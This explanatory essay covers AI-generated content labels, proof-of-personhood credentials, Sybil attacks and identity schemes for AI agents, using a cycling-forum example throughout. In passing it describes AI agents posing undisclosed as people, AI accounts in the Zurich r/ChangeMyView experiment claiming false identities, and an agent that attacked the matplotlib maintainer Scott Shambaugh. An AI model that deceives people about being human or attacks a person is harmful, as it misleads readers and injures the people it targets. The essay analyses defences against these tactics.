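A label shows how a picture was made, but readers tend to take it as a sign of whether the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this with 1,354 people from the United States and the EU. Everyone judged the same 24 simulated news posts, which combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and one saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The researchers told both groups that saw labels that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated.

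The labels helped with the posts they were meant for, which were false claims illustrated with AI images. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. An old photograph with an invented caption, for example, can seem more trustworthy because it has no AI label.

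Together, these effects left people no better at telling true claims from false ones. On a score where 0 means guessing, the groups with labels averaged 0.41 and the group without labels averaged 0.47. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse overall. There is stronger evidence that people treat a label as a judgment of whether the claim is true, since the results for three of the four combinations of image and claim changed in the direction this predicts.

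Labels on text have a similar effect on belief. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of UK adults saw a text labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. Earlier experiments disagreed on whether labels change how credible a text seems, possibly because many recruited volunteers who differ from the general public.

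The wording of a label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* found that labels describing how a post was made and labels warning that it could mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts. But a label that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post, so a warning that the post could mislead, with or without a mention of AI, was better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Real TikTok posts with AI labels did receive fewer likes, so stated intentions may understate the effect of labels on a platform.

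Labelling an agent in a conversation probably won't weaken its good arguments, since chatbots were about as persuasive when people knew they were talking to an AI. The main benefit of the label may be to stop readers from counting ten agents that complain about the same brake as ten independent riders who had trouble with it. These experiments labelled individual pictures and texts, and didn't test whether labels on several agreeing accounts would lead readers to discount their agreement.

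## Can proof of being a person hold up?

Proof that an account holder is a person can limit how many accounts one operator runs, and it raises the price of each extra account. It can't show who wrote a post, because a person can let an agent use a verified account. The largest private system of this kind covers about 0.2% of the world's population, so estimates of its effect on online discussion are still projections.

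### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one actor gains influence by operating many identities that a system counts as separate. Someone who runs 500 accounts on the cycling forum is carrying out one, and so is a company that buys votes for its own post. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US Federal Communications Commission received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules.

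A website receives only messages, and one computer can send them under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that nobody can prevent these attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions (*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, 2026).

Identities that are easy to replace also harm honest people. If anyone with a bad reputation can return under a new name, a forum has to distrust every newcomer, for instance by hiding their posts for 14 days. The same paper cites Friedman and Resnick, who showed that a forum can avoid this if each person gets one free pseudonym that they can't replace.

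### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without saying which person. The 2024 proposal has 32 authors, from organisations including OpenAI, Microsoft and the University of Oxford. It requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace or link what the holder does with it. The proposal relies on the claim that AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

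A rider who wants to join the cycling forum first enrols with an issuer, such as a government office. Tobin South, one of the 32 authors, says in MIT's *3 Questions* that people will have to show up in person or already have a relationship with the government, such as through a tax number. The issuer checks that it hasn't given this rider a credential before. In one common design, the rider's phone then creates a long secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.

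When the rider signs up, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name:

pseudonym = *H*(secret, name of service)

*H* is a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same output, but nobody can work back from the output to the secret. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a fact without revealing the data behind it. The proof convinces the forum that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer signed, and the forum learns nothing else about the rider.

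If the rider tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum refuses it. If the forum bans the rider, it blocks that pseudonym, so the rider can't come back under a new name with the same credential. On a news site, the formula gives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell that they share a member. This property is called unlinkability, and it holds even if the issuer tries to help the sites, because the issuer never saw the secret.

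A forum could also allow three accounts per person, as Adler and colleagues mention. One way is to add a number from 1 to 3 to the inputs of *H*. Each rider then has three pseudonyms that look unrelated, and an attempt to open a fourth account has to repeat one of them.

The proposal favours several competing issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. This weakens the limit on accounts per person, because if the forum accepts five issuers, one person can open five accounts, and an operator who wants 10,000 accounts needs only 2,000 people.

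*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines these ideas and gives efficient methods that meet the definitions. It also adds a second type of credential, which people issue to each other to record real relationships. The framework relies on trusted authorities to check that each person enrols only once. If an authority enrols someone twice, the one-enrolment limit fails however good the cryptography is.

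### Governments, iris scanners and friends as issuers

| Issuer | Coverage | Privacy | Likely errors | Who people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Most people with official documents | The state knows who enrols | Excludes people without documents | The state |
| Biometric company | Nearly 18 million for World, the best-known | No name needed, but nobody can replace a leaked iris scan | Fails for some bodies, may confuse two people | The company and its scanners |
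| Web of trust | Usually thousands | No documents or scans | Excludes isolated people, accepts fakes that members vouch for | Other members |

Governments have the best starting point because they already keep records of who exists. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital wallet that holds their identity data, with one set of data per person in each country. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) explains that a forum can't simply ask for this data, because sites that see the plain data can recognise the same person elsewhere, and because registration rules apply from 24 December 2026 to any service that wants to ask a wallet for data.

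Porcelli proposes that a single registered issuer check the wallet and return a limited number of anonymous tokens. The browser uses one at each site, and the site learns only that the token is valid. This could work with the planned wallets, but a token doesn't contain a pseudonym, so the forum couldn't use it to recognise a banned rider who returns. The limit per person also depends on a wallet feature that isn't available yet. A design with a zero-knowledge proof and a pseudonym for each site would solve both problems, but nobody can deploy it yet.

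World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. It turns the scan into a code, checks that the code is new and issues a credential called World ID. A company co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, led World's development. Users don't have to show a passport, which helps people without one and people who distrust their government.

The check for duplicates gets harder as the system grows, because the software compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. With *N* people enrolled and a probability *e* that two different people's codes match by mistake, the chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer is about *N* × *e*. Keeping that chance below 1 in 1,000 requires an *e* below about 1 in 18 billion with 18 million people enrolled, and below 1 in a trillion with a billion people.

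Biometric systems can also fail people after they enrol. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta writes that India's national identity system, Aadhaar, has reportedly cut eligible people off from food rations when its checks failed, and that manual work can wear down fingerprints.

In a web of trust, existing members vouch for new ones. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a prototype in which two open-source programmers meet at an event and sign credentials for each other. One of them then applies for contributor access to a project, using a personhood credential and the other's signature.

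In a Sybil attack, an operator can create 1,000 fake members who all vouch for each other, so detection software looks for groups with few links to everyone else. This assumes that few real members will vouch for a fake. It also assumes that real members are well connected, so it can mistake a newcomer with one friend for a fake. The approach suits small communities better than large platforms. The Ğ1 currency, which relies on a web of trust, had 2,590 members in April 2020, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025).

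### How many people have one

World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and had verified nearly 18 million people by April 2026. InternetUA reports that this is less than 2% of its goal of a billion people. At its average rate between those dates, World would need more than a century to reach that goal. Growth could speed up, since World ID now works with Tinder, Zoom and Docusign, and the World Foundation raised $52 million in July (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). But the company behind the project began laying off staff in June, and several countries have temporarily banned or investigated it. People also still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

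Issuers' own totals can be misleading. DiResta describes leaked audio from 2025 in which the founder of another provider, Humanity Protocol, admitted that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million "Human IDs". Older systems are much smaller. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand.

Demand for such credentials is also low on social media. In a survey by DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use them for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would use them for social media. The respondents were Americans, and people may act differently from what they say in a survey when a favourite forum requires a credential.

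### Reddit checks only suspicious accounts

Reddit chose a much lighter approach. On 25 March 2026 it announced that accounts with signs of automation would have to show that a person is behind them, which most users never have to do. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that those that fail may face restrictions. Reddit also introduced an "[App]" label for permitted automated accounts, according to PPC Land's *reddit bots threaten ad quality heres how the platform fights back*.

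Flagged Reddit users can verify that they are human with Face ID or a passkey, a login key usually unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Sources differ on whether World ID is already an option or only under consideration. Government ID is a last resort where the law requires it. Chief executive Steve Huffman said in Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* that the company prefers outside tools that won't reveal users' identities to Reddit or their Reddit usernames to anyone else. Even so, Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* reports that co-founder Alexis Ohanian wondered how to persuade users to accept face scans.

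The rule makes a detector's mistakes much less harmful. In the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, a detector flagged 45,000 agents and 9,500 people. If the platform bans everyone it flags, those people lose their accounts, but if it asks them to verify, most of them lose only a few seconds. The detector also missed 5,000 agents, and a platform with a rule like Reddit's wouldn't ask them to verify.

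The bigger weakness is that Face ID and passkeys don't check whether a person has verified before. They show that somebody unlocked a device, so one person with a phone could probably pass the check for 50 accounts. Reddit's check can stop unattended software, but it isn't a personhood credential and doesn't stop a Sybil attack.

Novaknown argues that the accounts in the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView would have passed a personhood check, because each had a researcher behind it and Reddit allows people to write posts with AI. A limit of one account per person would have been a much bigger obstacle. Moderators released comments from 33 accounts, and to run that many the researchers would have needed 33 people willing to lend a credential. They could still have posted all 1,783 comments from one account, at about 15 a day. But if that account had claimed to be a trauma counselor in one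 thread and a sexual assault survivor in another, anyone reading its history might have become suspicious.

### Renting a credential

An operator that needs more accounts than it has people can pay others to use theirs. Suppose a platform allows one account per person and people rent out their credentials for $5 a month. A network of 10,000 accounts would then cost $50,000 a month. In the NATO centre's price experiment, a fake X account cost 1.3 euro cents, so 10,000 would cost about €130, paid once.

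The $5 rent is an assumption, because there is no good evidence on what people would charge. The network would cost $10,000 a month at $1 and $200,000 at $20. The earlier example account earns $0.20 a day, or $6 in a 30-day month. It would make $1 after a rent of $5, before setup and model costs, but would lose money at a rent of $7.

Credentials also make bans more expensive for operators, who have to find another person for each account they lose instead of just buying a new account. The state campaign in the earlier example replaced 5,000 accounts a week, so it would need about 260,000 new people a year. Renting their credentials for the first month would cost about $108,000 a month, compared with $43,000 for bought accounts. A government could afford that, but it would have trouble recruiting that many people without any of them talking to a journalist.

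The main advantage of credentials over verification puzzles is that each person has only one credential from each issuer. One worker can solve thousands of puzzles, and by 2010 companies were selling human puzzle-solving for as little as $1 per thousand, according to Porcelli.

People have already rented out their proof of personhood. Idena verified its members by having them all take a test at the same time, and operators whom Porcelli calls "puppeteers" rented keys from members. Idena was small, so renting doesn't require a large market. Adler and colleagues warn that if services don't limit how often someone can use a credential, "authentication farms" could emerge, where people verify accounts and hand them to AI.

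*zk-X509* (2026) states that no cryptographic method can stop a willing person from letting someone else use their credential. Issuers can make sharing less convenient by locking the credential to a device or making it expire unless the holder proves their identity again. According to *BioBind* (2026), World has draft specifications for rechecking a holder's face. In one of them, a protected cloud server would see the raw biometric data, which would somewhat reduce the holder's privacy.

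Frequent checks would burden everyone. If each account had to pass a one-minute check every week, the people renting out 10,000 accounts to a network would spend about 167 hours a week on checks, roughly four full-time jobs. The real users of a platform with 10 million of them would spend about 167,000 hours a week.

The law can also discourage renting. In South Korea, sharing a national digital certificate is a crime, according to *zk-X509*. But unlinkability makes such a law hard to enforce. Each service sees only its own pseudonym for a person, so nobody can notice that one credential has opened accounts on forty platforms within an hour. *zk-X509* describes stopping voluntary sharing without giving up privacy as an open problem.

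Credentials also share a weakness with verification puzzles, since someone can verify an account honestly and then connect an agent to it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that services look for other signs of an agent, such as activity at all hours.

A credential can make it harder to fake agreement, but it can't guarantee that a person wrote what an account posts. If a single issuer gives each person one credential and nobody rents theirs out, ten complaints about a brake from ten verified accounts come from ten people, but all ten may have asked the same chatbot what to write.

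### Giving agents an identity

Some agents have good reason to identify themselves. If the labelled cycling agent that gives free repair advice identifies itself, the forum can admit it and block impostors that use its name.

Porcelli describes Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signed traffic in which an agent signs each request to a website with its operator's secret key. The site checks the signature with a matching public key. Since nobody else has the secret key, a valid signature shows that the request comes from that operator's agent.

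Other credentials describe what an agent can do. In an example from *AgentDID* (2026), an issuer signs a statement that an agent scored 0.785 out of 1 on a test of planning and tool use. That might help the forum decide whether to rely on the agent's repair advice, but even a high score doesn't show whose interests the agent serves.

A link to a responsible person is more useful for that. One approach extends the standards behind "sign in with" buttons, so that a person can give an agent limited permissions and withdraw them later. Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to a personhood credential instead. The forum would learn that a real person stands behind the agent, but not who that person is. It could also see whether three agents praising the same brake belonged to one person. If an agent misbehaved, the forum could suspend its owner's right to bring in any agents.

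This would have helped with MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh. Its operator later came forward but stayed anonymous. If matplotlib had required agents to have a personhood credential, it could have blocked the operator and every other agent that person ran. But the credential wouldn't have revealed the operator's identity, so Shambaugh still wouldn't have known whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that would trace agents to their owners, but says the infrastructure doesn't exist yet.

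Counting the agents themselves doesn't work, because an operator can copy one at almost no cost. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard can guarantee that agents are distinct. World is trying to link agents to people commercially, and the proof-of-human tools it launched for banks in October also verify AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

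All these methods identify only agents whose operators cooperate. An undisclosed agent can leave out the signature, as human visitors do. The forum could block unsigned visitors only if people could also prove they are people, as in Porcelli's design. Even then, a program could enter with its owner's token, which Porcelli deliberately allows. Porcelli also acknowledges that a page may be machine-written even if a person vouches for it.

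### Objections and replies

Credentials could exclude people who have done nothing wrong. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can use different kinds of evidence and that services can keep their basic functions open to everyone. They add that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and a credential might be easier for them to get than that identity. This is a reasonable reply if the credential stays optional.

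An optional credential may not stay optional in practice. Adler and colleagues cite an economic argument that if honest people can easily prove something, those who don't will look suspicious. The strength of this effect depends on how many people verify. Suppose a forum has 9,500 people and 500 undisclosed agents, and no agent can get a credential. If 25% of the people verify, agents make up 6.6% of the unverified accounts, only slightly more than their 5% share of all accounts. If 90% verify, agents make up 34%. Readers would then have good reason to distrust unverified accounts, although about two-thirds of those accounts would still belong to people.

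Many of those people may have serious reasons not to verify. A dissident might fear that the government could link a credential to their posts. Unlinkability is a strong protection against linking through the credential itself, since even an issuer that works with the websites can't match the pseudonyms. But it doesn't hide the user's network address or browser, which can identify people without any credential. Most users also can't check the cryptography and have to trust that the issuer built it as promised. A hostile government could also refuse to give dissidents a credential.

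Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could also create fraudulent credentials for its own purposes. A state that runs influence campaigns could issue 10,000 credentials for people who don't exist, and unlinkability would make the fakes hard to spot. A platform that accepts credentials from every government would be trusting Iran and Russia not to do this, but refusing credentials from some countries would exclude their citizens.

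The usual answer to concentrated power is to have several issuers, so that people can leave one they distrust. Each extra issuer, though, lets a person hold more accounts and is one more organisation that could cheat. Audits would help catch cheating, but competition wouldn't stop credentials from spreading to new uses. DiResta compares the credentials to US Social Security numbers, which began in 1936 as a way to record payments. The card was marked as not for identification, yet federal agencies and banks gradually made the number a national identifier.

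DiResta proposes requiring proof of personhood only where counting people matters, such as votes, reviews and petitions, and leaving much of the internet open to unverified users. The cycling forum could require a credential to vote on answers but not to ask a question. A marketer would then have to pay a verified person for every fake vote, while a beginner with a squealing brake could still get help without a credential.
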